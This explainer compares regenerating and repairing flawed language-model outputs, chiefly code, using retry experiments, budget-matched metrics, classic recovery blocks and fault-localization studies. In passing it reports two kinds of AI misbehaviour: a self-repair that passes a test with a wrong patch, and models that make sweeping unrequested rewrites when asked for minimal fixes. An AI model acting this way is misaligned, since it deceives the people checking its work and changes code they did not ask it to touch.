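# Regenerating or Repairing Flawed AI Outputs

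## What are the options when an AI output is wrong?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write usable text and computer code, but sometimes their output is faulty. A faulty output can be regenerated or repaired. Regeneration, also called resampling, discards the output and draws a new one from the original request. In repair, the model or a person corrects the existing output. The choice comes up whenever a programmer looks at broken code from an AI assistant, and also in automated systems that retry failed work unsupervised. Most research on this choice concerns code, because a computer can test a program in seconds at almost no cost.

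### Why a second try can differ from the first

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same request can yield different outputs.

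A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a wrong token a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same, but at 0.2 the right token's share drops to about 12%. At zero, known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so it repeats the mistake on every try. While preparing an experiment on retries for *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that the models returned a byte-identical program each time under greedy decoding, and therefore ran every retry at temperature 0.8.

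The model normally stays the same between tries, but the contents of its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once, can change. The window holds the request, any documents supplied with it, and any earlier attempts or error messages that someone has added. A retry can benefit from an earlier failure only through that text.

Detecting a wrong output also requires a verifier, which accepts or rejects outputs. A verifier can be a set of tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second model that assigns scores, or a person. Some verifiers return only pass or fail, while others also return a reason. In the experiments in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), a failed test produced either the error that stopped the program or an example input on which the program's answer differed from the expected one.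 Verifiers also make mistakes. A faulty output that the verifier accepts is called a false positive, and its defect stays hidden.

### One faulty function and its remedies

Suppose someone asks a model for a function, in the programming language Python, that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The model writes:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s += i
    return s
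```

In Python, `range(1, n)` stops at n − 1, so the function leaves out the last number. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. A test that runs `total(5)` fails because the function returns 10 instead of 15.

Under blind resampling, the software resends the original request unchanged. The model may write the same loop with `n + 1`, use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead of a loop, or repeat the mistake. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) uses the term strictly, for prompts that omit the failed program, the test result and the record of which lines ran.

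A new attempt with a note also leaves out the failed program but adds a line to the request, such as "the sum must include n itself". Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tried this on a simulated robot arm that runs programs written by a model. When a program failed, a set of rules assigned the failure one of 14 labels, and a fixed table supplied short instructions for that label, such as "grasp the object before lifting it". The model then wrote a complete new program.

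Self-repair puts the faulty function into the context window along with the test's message that `total(5)` returned 10 instead of the expected 15. Olausson and colleagues divide the process into four steps: the model writes a program, the computer runs the tests and collects the error message, a model explains what went wrong, and a model uses all of this to write a corrected program. A single call can produce both the explanation and the correction. Here the explanation might be that the loop ends one number early, and the correction would be `range(1, n + 1)`. One known risk is anchoring, a model's tendency to repeat or stay close to a failed attempt that is in its prompt.

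Self-repair can also produce a wrong fix that passes the test. If the model changes the last line to `return s + 5`, `total(5)` returns 15 and passes, but `total(3)` returns 8 instead of 6.

A local edit replaces one suspect stretch of code and keeps the rest. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, software picks the most suspicious span, and the model fills the gap between the unchanged code before and after it. For `total`, the gap would be the `for` line. The choice of gap gives the model information about the failure, even if it sees no error message.

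In human patching, a person reads the function and types `+ 1`. The person may know things that aren't in the request or the test, such as what the function should do with a negative number.

Rollback needs a different example, because it applies to agents: models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Take an agent with two steps to do:

1. Copy the customer table into a working file.
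2. Delete the duplicate rows from the working file.

The agent copies the data correctly, then deletes both copies of every duplicated row. Rollback returns the agent to a state saved after the copying, and it tries the deletion again. A full restart would repeat the copying too. Repairing in place would mean working out which rows to put back.

These options fall along a range, based on how much of the failed attempt carries over into the next one and how much information about the failure comes with it.

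| Option | What survives of the failed attempt | Information about the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | Nothing | None |
| New attempt with a note | Nothing | A short instruction |
| Self-repair | The full output, as material to revise | The verifier's message, sometimes with a written diagnosis |
| Local edit | Everything outside one span | Where the fault probably lies |
| Human patching | Usually almost everything | Whatever the person can find out |
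| Rollback | The work done before the saved state | None, unless someone adds a note |

Researchers can vary the two quantities separately to work out which one matters. Verma retried failed programs in four ways. The first added nothing to the request. The second added the failed program and said only that it was incorrect, so any change in the success rate came from including the old code. The third replaced that notice with the test output, which isolated the value of the diagnostic information. The fourth also asked the model to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

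In their main comparisons, Aphale and Singh withheld the failed program and varied the note given to the model. With notes that matched the failure, the model recovered 85.3% of 252 initial failures within five retries, against 68.3% for blind resampling. Notes taken from other failures on the same task, with a different label wherever one was available, did about as well, at 86.1%. The uncertainty still allows a difference of about five or six points in either direction. Even so, the notes most likely worked as general advice about the task, which the model could have used from the start, so a successful retry has not necessarily made use of the failure before it.

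### Counting attempts fairly

Let p be the chance that a single attempt passes the verifier. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance that at least one draw succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, even without any feedback.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with an average over many tasks can mislead. If a model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, its average single-try rate is 30%, but five tries solve just under 50% of the tasks because resampling does nothing when p is zero. The formula also counts a wrong output as a success if the verifier accepts it.

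Since extra tries help on their own, a fair test of repair must give regeneration the same number of extra tries, which is called a matched budget. Verma shows how a test without one can mislead. One of the models tested, with 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), solved 56.6% of 378 short Python tasks at the first try. Up to eight rounds of self-repair with real test output raised this to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But up to eight blind redraws, made without feedback, reached 74.9%.

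To match budgets, Olausson and colleagues count every program the model writes, so they compare ten initial programs with one repair each to twenty independent draws. The formula above does not apply to successive repairs, because each repair builds on the one before and is not an independent draw. Aphale and Singh therefore report a separate measure, recovery@k, the share of initially failed attempts that the system solves within k successive retries. It excludes everything the model got right the first time, so it is not comparable with a pass@k figure for the same model.

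Comparisons between methods also depend on whether they count attempts or tokens. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* gives each method 16 attempts, but a local edit may run to only 256 tokens, while a new solution may run to 512, or to 1,536 on the benchmark with the longest tasks. Tokens are closer to what users pay for. In Verma's experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, blind resampling used 63,000 output tokens, self-repair with test output used 129,000, and the version with a prose diagnosis used 345,000, partly because a method that succeeds sooner stops sooner. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found the opposite order on four other models, where self-repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling and did at least as well for all but the weakest model. A result measured in attempts may not hold when measured in tokens, so it helps when a study reports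 both. Aphale and Singh do, and the advantage of their notes over blind resampling shrinks only a little, from 17.1 points with five retries to 14.7 points with 5,000 tokens.

### Backward and forward recovery

Engineers worked on a version of this problem long before language models existed. In 1975 the British computer scientist Brian Randell published *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted 1978), which dealt with errors caused by mistakes left in a system's design as well as by hardware failures. That paper introduced the recovery block, as Randell and Xu (2025) recall in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*.

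*Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) describes the recovery block, which contains several versions of the same routine and an acceptance test. The computer runs the first version and applies the test. If the test fails, the computer restores the state from before that version started and runs the next one. In the paper's example, a database update has a fast version, then a slower but more reliable one, then one that only warns that the update did not go through. The test checks that the data are still valid. If no version passes, the failure counts as an error in the larger block around it, which recovers in the same way. The system does not try to work out what went wrong, but it logs the error for people to look at later.

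Backward error recovery restores a good state and continues from there, while forward error recovery continues from the bad state and corrects it. Regeneration and rollback are backward methods. Self-repair, local edits and human patching are forward methods, though real systems mix the two. In one of Aphale and Singh's comparisons, the model edited its failed program after the simulator had put the robot and its objects back where they started, so recovery was forward for the code and backward for the scene. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, note that a system can also use the two methods in turn, rolling back first and then trying forward recovery if the error persists.

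Backward recovery discards all work done since the saved state, including the parts that were correct. Forward recovery can be much more efficient, but someone or something has to identify the fault, or at least all of its consequences. Randell and colleagues considered forward recovery unsuitable for design faults because, they argued, a program able to diagnose such faults automatically would be so complex that it would introduce new ones. Self-repair is an attempt at this kind of automatic diagnosis. Their objection was reasonable for the software of 1978, but whether it applies to today's models is an empirical question.

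Backward recovery is also limited, because restoring a saved state cannot undo every effect. If the agent with the customer table had emailed the damaged file to a client, restoring the table would not recall the email. Randell and colleagues call the remedy compensation, a further action that offsets the earlier one. If a stock database has wrongly recorded that items left the warehouse, a second entry can record the arrival of replacements, but that will probably not be enough if the system has already ordered new stock.

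Recovery blocks also rest on assumptions that carry over to regeneration. Two of the assumptions listed in Melliar-Smith's NASA report, *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (1983), are that the acceptance test recognises errors and that the alternative versions are independent of one another and of the test. Melliar-Smith worried most about independence, even though programmers could write those versions separately. In blind resampling, all the versions come from one model. For conventional systems, Avižienis and colleagues distinguish elusive faults, which come and go and can be handled by running the same design again, from solid faults, which call for a separately designed version. By analogy, an off-by-one error that the model makes on one draw in three will probably disappear on a redraw. If the model misreads the request nearly every time, a redraw will usually repeat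 the misreading, and p in the formula is close to zero.

### What separates a good choice from a bad one

Most experiments report the chance of success, meaning the chance that the verifier accepts an output within a given budget. This measure alone would count `return s + 5` as a success, so defects in accepted outputs need a separate measure. These defects are harder to count because finding them takes a better verifier than the one that missed them.

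The last measure is how much checking each strategy requires of people. Someone who already knows the old `total` can review a patch by reading one changed line, but if a redraw replaces the loop with a formula, they must read the whole new function. Even a small change still requires a check of the whole output. Avižienis and colleagues describe fault removal as verification, diagnosis and correction, followed by verification again, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

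## When tests show that code is wrong, does repair beat a fresh attempt?

In 2023, when most studies still compared self-repair with a single attempt, Olausson and colleagues compared it with independent attempts given the same budget. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Python problems, using the 164 short functions in HumanEval and 300 APPS tasks that range from introductory exercises to competition problems.

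Their experiment uses a "repair tree". The request is the root, several first drafts branch off it, and each failed draft branches into one or more repairs. With n drafts and m repairs of each, the tree holds n + nm programs. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each (20 programs) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. Two drafts with ten repairs each (22 programs) had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 independent drafts.

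Across the models Olausson and colleagues tested, extra drafts improved the repair tree's results relative to independent draws, while extra repairs of each draft were rarely worth the added computation. Ten repairs of one draft all start from the same mistakes. Olausson and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that more drafts give a better chance that at least one is close to a correct program.

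Repair is the better next step on a task only if the chance that a repair of the failed draft passes (r) is higher than the chance that a fresh attempt passes (p). A high r isn't enough, because tasks that are easy to repair are usually easy to solve with a fresh attempt too. Repair is the worse choice where r is 60% and p is 70%, but the better one where r is 10% and p is 4%. GPT-3.5 gained very little from repair on APPS as a whole, but up to 34% over the baseline on the competition problems, where fresh attempts seldom passed.

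### Who writes the diagnosis

To find out what keeps r low, Olausson and colleagues compared repairs based on GPT-4's own explanations of failed code with repairs based on human explanations. Sixteen people together wrote two explanations for each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. The rate rose from 42.6% to 62.2% on introductory problems and from 3.7% to 14.7% on competition problems.

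On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 written by people. People were slightly more likely to propose a different overall approach, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. This part of the study did not compare repair with fresh attempts or record how long people took, so it identifies diagnosis as a bottleneck but does not show that human help is worth the time it takes.

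A stronger model can also supply the diagnosis. When GPT-4 explained the faults in GPT-3.5's programs, GPT-3.5 did better at every budget by repairing them than by making fresh attempts. This has limited practical use, because anyone with access to GPT-4 could have asked it to write the program.

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, found a similar pattern with thirteen newer open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. On competition problems from the website Codeforces, models that retried with their earlier failures in view and no commentary solved 52.8% within ten attempts. Adding the model's own written feedback raised this to 57.0%, and feedback from the best outside model raised it to 68.7%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best outside model for each model after seeing the results.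 The models also saw their earlier failures in all three conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether blind resampling would have worked better.

### What a placebo separates

One of Verma's four kinds of retry shows the model its failed program and says only that the program is incorrect. This retry serves as a placebo. Comparing it with blind resampling measures the effect of showing the old code, and comparing it with a retry that includes real test output measures the effect of that output.

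Verma ran these retries on three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, using tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks solved within eight retries and the output tokens used.

| Added to the request on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 74.9%, 63k tokens | 77.8%, 76k | 82.0%, 49k |
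| Failed program and a notice (placebo) | 68.8%, 90k | 70.9%, 89k | 80.2%, 59k |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8%, 129k | 73.5%, 84k | 81.0%, 55k |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8%, 345k | 74.3%, 284k | 82.8%, 122k |

Showing the old program lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6.1 and 6.9 points. Adding real test output then raised scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three sizes, but none of those gains was distinguishable from chance. At 7 billion parameters, the written diagnosis scored 0.8 points, or three tasks, higher than blind resampling and used two and a half times as many tokens.

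The result for the smaller models is more convincing because the test output gave them an advantage. It quoted failing inputs from the same suite that scored the programs, yet the smaller models that saw it still did worse than those that saw no test output.

### How to measure anchoring

Verma's explanation is anchoring, which the experiment measured by comparing the text of each attempt with the one before. The similarity score is the share of the two programs that matches in order, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model could see its failed program than under blind resampling. Between 33% and 68% of retries with the failed program visible scored above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% of blind resamples, and a near-copy of a wrong program usually fails too.

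A good repair can also be a near-copy of the flawed code. Changing `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)` in the function `total` fixes it completely, but the similarity score is still about 0.97. The written diagnosis provides better evidence. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, it lowered the similarity and produced the best results of the three conditions that showed the old code. At 1.5 billion, it also lowered the similarity, but all three conditions tied.

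Verma also tested other explanations. To check whether small models handle long prompts badly, one test added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt, and the success rate changed by no more than the noise. This control is imperfect because it used first attempts, while the harm from old code appears on retries. Compression of the model's parameters did not explain the penalty, since the smallest model lost 6.3 points with test output when uncompressed and 6.1 when compressed. The penalty also appeared in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo lowered the success rate by 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7 billion.

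Across six configurations, the placebo's penalty fell almost linearly as first attempts improved, from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the tasks on its first attempt to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Verma concludes that being tied to a draft does less harm when the draft is better. Some of this trend is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer tasks at first has fewer retries to lose. Dividing each penalty by the share of tasks that failed at first removes that effect. The adjusted penalty is 14% to 18% of failed tasks for the four weakest configurations, and 11% and 7% for the two strongest, so it shrinks mainly among the strongest configurations.

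The quality of first drafts may also explain a much larger gap in Aphale and Singh's robot experiment, which used the same 7-billion-parameter model that was barely affected by anchoring on MBPP+. When the model edited its failed robot program, it recovered only 21.4% of failures within five retries, even though the prompt included notes on the failure. Blind resampling recovered 68.3%. The model's first drafts were poor, with a 19.3% success rate in a related run on new scenes. The edit prompt also told the model to revise a program rather than write one, so the old code may not account for the whole gap.

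### Where self-repair did as well or better

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur) reports a more favourable result for repair with larger models. Each model had five attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems, either one draft and up to four successive repairs or five independent drafts. The call counts in the table below are calculated from the number of problems each model solved in each round.

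| Model | Self-repair | Resampling | Tokens per call, repair | Tokens per call, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% (195k tokens, 341 calls) | 79.9% (219k, 820 calls) | 572 | 267 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% (155k, 268 calls) | 86.0% (255k, 820 calls) | 578 | 311 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% (112k, 236 calls) | 90.9% (231k, 820 calls) | 475 | 282 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% (102k, 225 calls) | 92.7% (223k, 820 calls) | 453 | 272 |

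An average call in the repair condition used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens as a resampling call, presumably because a repair prompt also includes the old program and the error message. This contradicts Arimbur's explanation for the token saving, which is that repair writes only a corrected function while resampling writes a whole solution each time.

Repair saved tokens because it stopped at the first success, while resampling always drew all five programs. With tests available, resampling could have stopped at the first success too, and it would then probably have used fewer tokens than repair. Repair would have kept its advantage only if resampling needed more than two draws on average per solved problem, which is very unlikely for models that solved 67% to 88% of the problems on the first try.

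The success rates are also hard to interpret because repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8, so the two conditions differ in randomness as well as feedback. Greedy decoding may improve a first draft, while sampling gives variety across five draws, so the mismatch could favor either method. Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison lacks a repair condition with random sampling.

The leads are also small. Repair was ahead by six problems for Scout and by four, or 2.4 points, for Llama 3.3 70B. With the same repair prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.9% after two repairs in one session and 87.8% in another, so variation between sessions alone could produce a 2.4-point lead. The safest reading is that repair roughly matched resampling for the three stronger models and did slightly worse for the weakest.

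A better repair prompt might give repair a clear advantage over redrawing. When Arimbur asked for step-by-step reasoning before each fix, Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.3% after only two repairs and Qwen3 reached 97.0%, both higher than with five redraws. But Arimbur had told the models to return only code in first drafts, so they could reason when repairing but not when redrawing. Redraws might also have improved if the models had been allowed to reason.

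This result fits Verma's better than it first appears. The model that did worse with repair on HumanEval had the lowest first-try rate of the four, 67.1%, while the other three had rates between 75.6% and 87.8%. If showing a model its old code does less harm as drafts improve, repair should match a fresh attempt at about this first-try rate. The exact rate at which they match means little, because the two experiments used different benchmarks, test suites and numbers of retries.

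### Which errors repair fixes

The kind of error also affects r. Across seven models, Arimbur found that repair eventually fixed about 77% of HumanEval failures caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs and gives a wrong answer. The message for an undefined name identifies exactly what is missing, while an assertion error, like the one `total(5)` triggers, shows that the answer is wrong but gives little hint of the cause. Most failures were assertion errors. On MBPP, which has shorter problems, models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

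Arimbur suggests that weaker models might do best by repairing errors that come with a clear message and resampling after wrong answers. These rates alone can't support that policy, because they measure how often repair succeeds (r) but not how often a fresh attempt does (p). A missing import is easy to repair, but the model may also include it on a fresh attempt. To test the policy, someone would have to resample the tasks that the programs failed and compare the success rates of repair and resampling for each type of error.

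### Failed tests help, but old code gets in the way

Repair ought to be most useful where fresh attempts keep failing. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, collected 290 such cases from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each case paired a task with one of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and none of eight earlier attempts had passed the visible tests. Every experimental condition then got four new attempts, and success required passing a further set of tests that never appeared in any prompt.

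| Prompt for the new attempts | Cases solved out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The original request (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six of the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and the same number of general reminders | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Blind resampling solved 25 cases that showing the model the failed program alone did not, and the reverse happened in 7. The prompts with old code also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a different one, so İşcan tested whether that sentence caused the harm. When it was added to the original request without any code, the model still solved 23 cases. The harm therefore came from including the program, or possibly from the longer prompt, which averaged 1,290 characters instead of 406.

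The reminders are a stricter placebo than a bare notice because they match the layout of the real evidence. With the same program in the prompt, the model solved 22 cases only when shown real failed tests and 7 only when shown the reminders. Evidence had a clear effect here, whereas Verma found almost none. İşcan's prompts could list six failed tests and concentrated on hard cases, and either difference might matter. The finding is also fragile, because the reminders did better in a separate sample of 60 cases, though only four cases separated the two conditions.

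Even at its best, evidence only offset the harm done by the old program, bringing repair level with blind resampling. The two methods solved mostly different cases, with just six in common, but this is weak support for using both, because two runs of blind resampling would also solve different cases by chance.

İşcan also looked for cases where repair might win. In the 109 cases where the best earlier draft passed at least a third of its visible tests, repair with failed tests solved ten more than blind resampling, but it solved eight fewer where the best draft passed none. This supports the idea that a nearly correct draft is worth keeping, though İşcan noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. In a follow-up on 69 near-misses, reported in *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), repair solved six more cases than blind resampling, a margin that would occur by chance about 7% of the time,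 and one more than its own placebo.

The main experiment in *Form, Not Content?* tested whether lessons from past errors could help instead. The model solved 10 of 40 hard cases when its prompt included learned error patterns, 12 when the prompt kept the same layout without the content, 8 with mismatched patterns and 7 with nothing added. It solved 8 cases both with and without training on error content. These counts cover only the visible tests and differ by only a few cases, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. İşcan's earlier *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) tested 26 ways of processing finished drafts from small models, including repair, and none beat generating several programs and selecting the best on the same budget.

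A list of failed tests means much less without the program that failed them. General advice, like the notes in Aphale and Singh's robot experiment, is useful whatever the model wrote before. When Aphale and Singh put such advice in the first request and adjusted the instruction to match, first-try success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. But the advice has to suit the task. In a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, notes that told the robot to grasp objects at the centre cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

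### Do the results hold for newer models?

The clearest evidence against repair comes from models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, which people run on their own computers. The larger models in these comparisons date from 2023 to 2025, while HumanEval and MBPP both date from 2021. Strong models leave so few of these older problems unsolved that it is hard to compare the methods. In Arimbur's main experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had only six HumanEval problems left unsolved after its repairs. The robot experiment had a similar limit. When Aphale and Singh tried a 32-billion-parameter model on block stacking, new attempts with notes and blind resampling both recovered the same 52 of 55 failures.

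The closest controlled test on commercial models of 2026 is *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses real software bugs instead of short programs. The researchers gave 75 bugs from open-source Python projects to an agent running OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, then retried each of its 181 failed attempts once under each of five conditions. The conditions differed in the record of the failure included in the agent's prompt. Every retry began from the original files, so the agent never patched its own failed patch.

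A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures. Retries with a transcript of the failed attempt fixed 39.2%, and retries with a digest of the test results fixed 35.4%. A lesson written by the model did no better than the transcript it summarised. The best result, 39.8%, came from the lesson and the digest together. None of these gains over a plain retry was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The plausible range runs from a small loss to a gain of about 19 points.

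Ye and colleagues also ran a control like the sixth condition in İşcan's study, in which the model was told only that the earlier attempt had failed. In a run that covered 156 of the failures, gpt-5.4-mini's fix rate was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with the notice alone. That was the only significant result among twelve planned comparisons, and the larger gpt-5.4 showed no clear difference.

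Still, the effect is in the opposite direction from Verma's, where small models succeeded less often after seeing the failure. Here, every form of information about the failure came with a higher success rate. Some of the gain may have little to do with diagnosis, because the agent sometimes finished without changing any file, and it did so less often when it had a record of the earlier failure. Some of the gain may also not be real progress, because when the researchers ran each project's full test suite, fixes from retries where the agent had seen earlier test results were more likely to have broken something else.

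This experiment gave both strategies the same number of attempts but not the same amount of money, since the transcript added about $0.004 to a retry that cost $0.021. There still seems to be no matched-budget test of the leading 2026 models on short programs. Such a test would need harder tasks than HumanEval, a placebo, and the same temperature and stopping rule for both strategies.

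## Should a repair change a few lines or rewrite the whole output?

In most of the experiments on short programs, the model wrote out a complete program whether it was repairing an old one or starting again. A local edit takes far fewer tokens, but it requires finding the right lines first.

### How software finds the suspect lines

Programmers call this search fault localization. One common automatic method treats a line as more suspicious the more often failing tests run it and the less often passing tests do, as *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) explains.

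Suppose a function should charge 5 for a parcel, add 3 if the parcel is heavy, and double the total for express delivery. The express step contains a mistake:

```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = cost + 3
    if express:
        cost = cost + 2   # should be cost * 2
    return cost
```

The software runs three tests and records which lines each one executes. `shipping(4, False)` correctly returns 5, and `shipping(12, False)` correctly returns 8. The third test fails because `shipping(4, True)` returns 7 instead of 10.

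The software then scores each line. A widely used score, the Ochiai formula, is

score = f / √(F × (f + p)),

where f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. Here F is 1.

| Line | f | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cost = cost + 2` | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| `cost = 5`, both `if` lines, `return cost` | 1 | 2 | 0.58 |
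| `cost = cost + 3` | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The line with the highest score becomes the gap for the model to fill.

The method needs tests that take different paths through the program. `total(5)` runs every line of the earlier function `total`, so if it is the only test, the faulty `for` line scores the same as all the others. Another problem is that code scores zero if no test runs it. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) points out that a test usually stops at its first failed check, so later code doesn't run unless another test reaches it.

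### Local edits against fresh attempts

In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Anik Jha applied this method to 488 faulty programs written by three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer and harder problems.

Using only public tests, which are all a deployed system would have, Jha could localize just 44 of the 488 failures. Another 212 programs passed every public test and failed only hidden ones, so there was no visible failure to trace. With the stronger hidden tests added, Jha could localize 177. In most of the other cases, the tied lines covered more than 60% of the function, and Jha's software made no edit.

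Each of the 177 failures then got 16 attempts under each of three conditions: blind resampling, an edit to the most suspicious span, and an edit to a random span of the same length. The random edit served as a placebo, to show whether the location mattered or any small change would do. (One failure had no blind attempts.)

| Condition | Share of attempts that passed | Failures solved within 16 attempts |
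|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | 10.1% | 49 |
| Edit to the suspect span | 4.3% | 12 |
| Edit to a random span | 1.1% | 2 |

The location probably helped, since edits there did better than random ones, although the difference wasn't statistically clear for any single model. Fresh attempts did much better than either kind of edit. They solved 40 failures that local edits did not, and the reverse happened in only 3 cases.

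In 48.9% of local edits, the model put back exactly the text the software had removed. The surrounding code acted as an anchor. The model had written the suspect line to fit that code, so the same line was often the most likely way to fill the gap. This repetition accounts for about half of the difference in pass rates between local edits and fresh attempts. Among attempts that changed the program, 8.5% of local edits passed, compared with 11.3% of fresh attempts.

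Jha then tried wider gaps on 155 of the failures, which raised the typical edit from one line to five. The models restored the old text less than 5% of the time, but the success rate barely changed for one model, rose for another and fell for the third. A version that widened the gap only when a narrow edit had changed nothing or repeated an earlier attempt was still 2.1 to 6.1 points behind fresh attempts.

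Comparing by output tokens helps local edits, but a fresh attempt still solved more failures. Local edits averaged 21.7 output tokens and fresh attempts averaged 371.1, so 16 local edits used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt. Those 16 edits together solved 6.8% of the failures, while a single fresh attempt solved 10.1%. Local edits are the better choice only when the token budget is too small for one fresh attempt. Counting input tokens would make them look worse, because their prompts include the old program.

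One of the three models, Gemma 4, did not show the effect. Its local edits passed 2.9 percentage points more often than its fresh attempts, but with only 34 failures, chance could easily explain the difference. Jha also ran a fourth model, Mistral Small, on 62 failures and found the widest gap, with 0.6% of local edits passing compared with 11.9% of fresh attempts.

All the clear results depend on hidden tests that a deployed system would lack. On the 44 failures that public tests could localize, 10.7% of local edits and 12.4% of fresh attempts passed, a difference too small to show which works better. The experiment also limited local edits, because the model saw no error message and could not choose which lines to change.

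### Repairs that turn into rewrites

Coding assistants usually have more freedom. They receive the faulty program and decide for themselves how much of it to change. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how much of that change the repair needed. Its creators took correct programs, had models insert between one and four one-line bugs, and kept only the versions that failed their tests. Since they knew where every bug was, they could calculate two scores:

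- Edit precision is the share of changed lines that the repair needed.
- Bug recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed.

If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both by changing ten lines, the model's recall is 100% but its precision is 20%. To judge the fix for each bug separately, the software combines the model's edit for that bug with the known fixes for the others and runs the tests. It then looks for the smallest part of the edit that still passes. A fix can use up to two more lines than the known one without losing credit, if those lines are needed.

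Every model's prompt included an instruction to make minimal edits. The table includes results from a second set of 484 programs with multi-line bugs, almost half of them in files from software repositories. The allowance for this second set was one extra line.

| Model | Bugs | Passed the tests | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | One-line | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
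| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | One-line | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One-line | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Multi-line | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-line | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-line | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-line | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about equally often on one-line bugs, but around 60% of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex changed did not need changing. Newer models are more precise, but their precision still varies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same pass rate on multi-line bugs, but their precision differed by 17 points. On a held-out set of one-line bugs, *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) measured 61.5% precision for GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed 86.1% of the tasks.

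Repairs that fixed every bug but made unnecessary edits were typically partial rewrites that the user had not asked for. Of those inspected by hand, 66.8% fixed the bug and also altered correct code, while 7.8% replaced the whole solution. The benchmark paper describes this behaviour as regeneration in place of debugging, which is too strong for most of these cases.

When the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Feedback was less useful than this instruction. Even with access to the tests and error messages, the coding agent Claude Code reached only about 50% precision.

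*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) reports the same habit on 400 short Python functions with inserted bugs. In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line off-by-one error by deleting five lines and adding 60, including input checks that no test required. Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut their excess editing by about a third and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 points.

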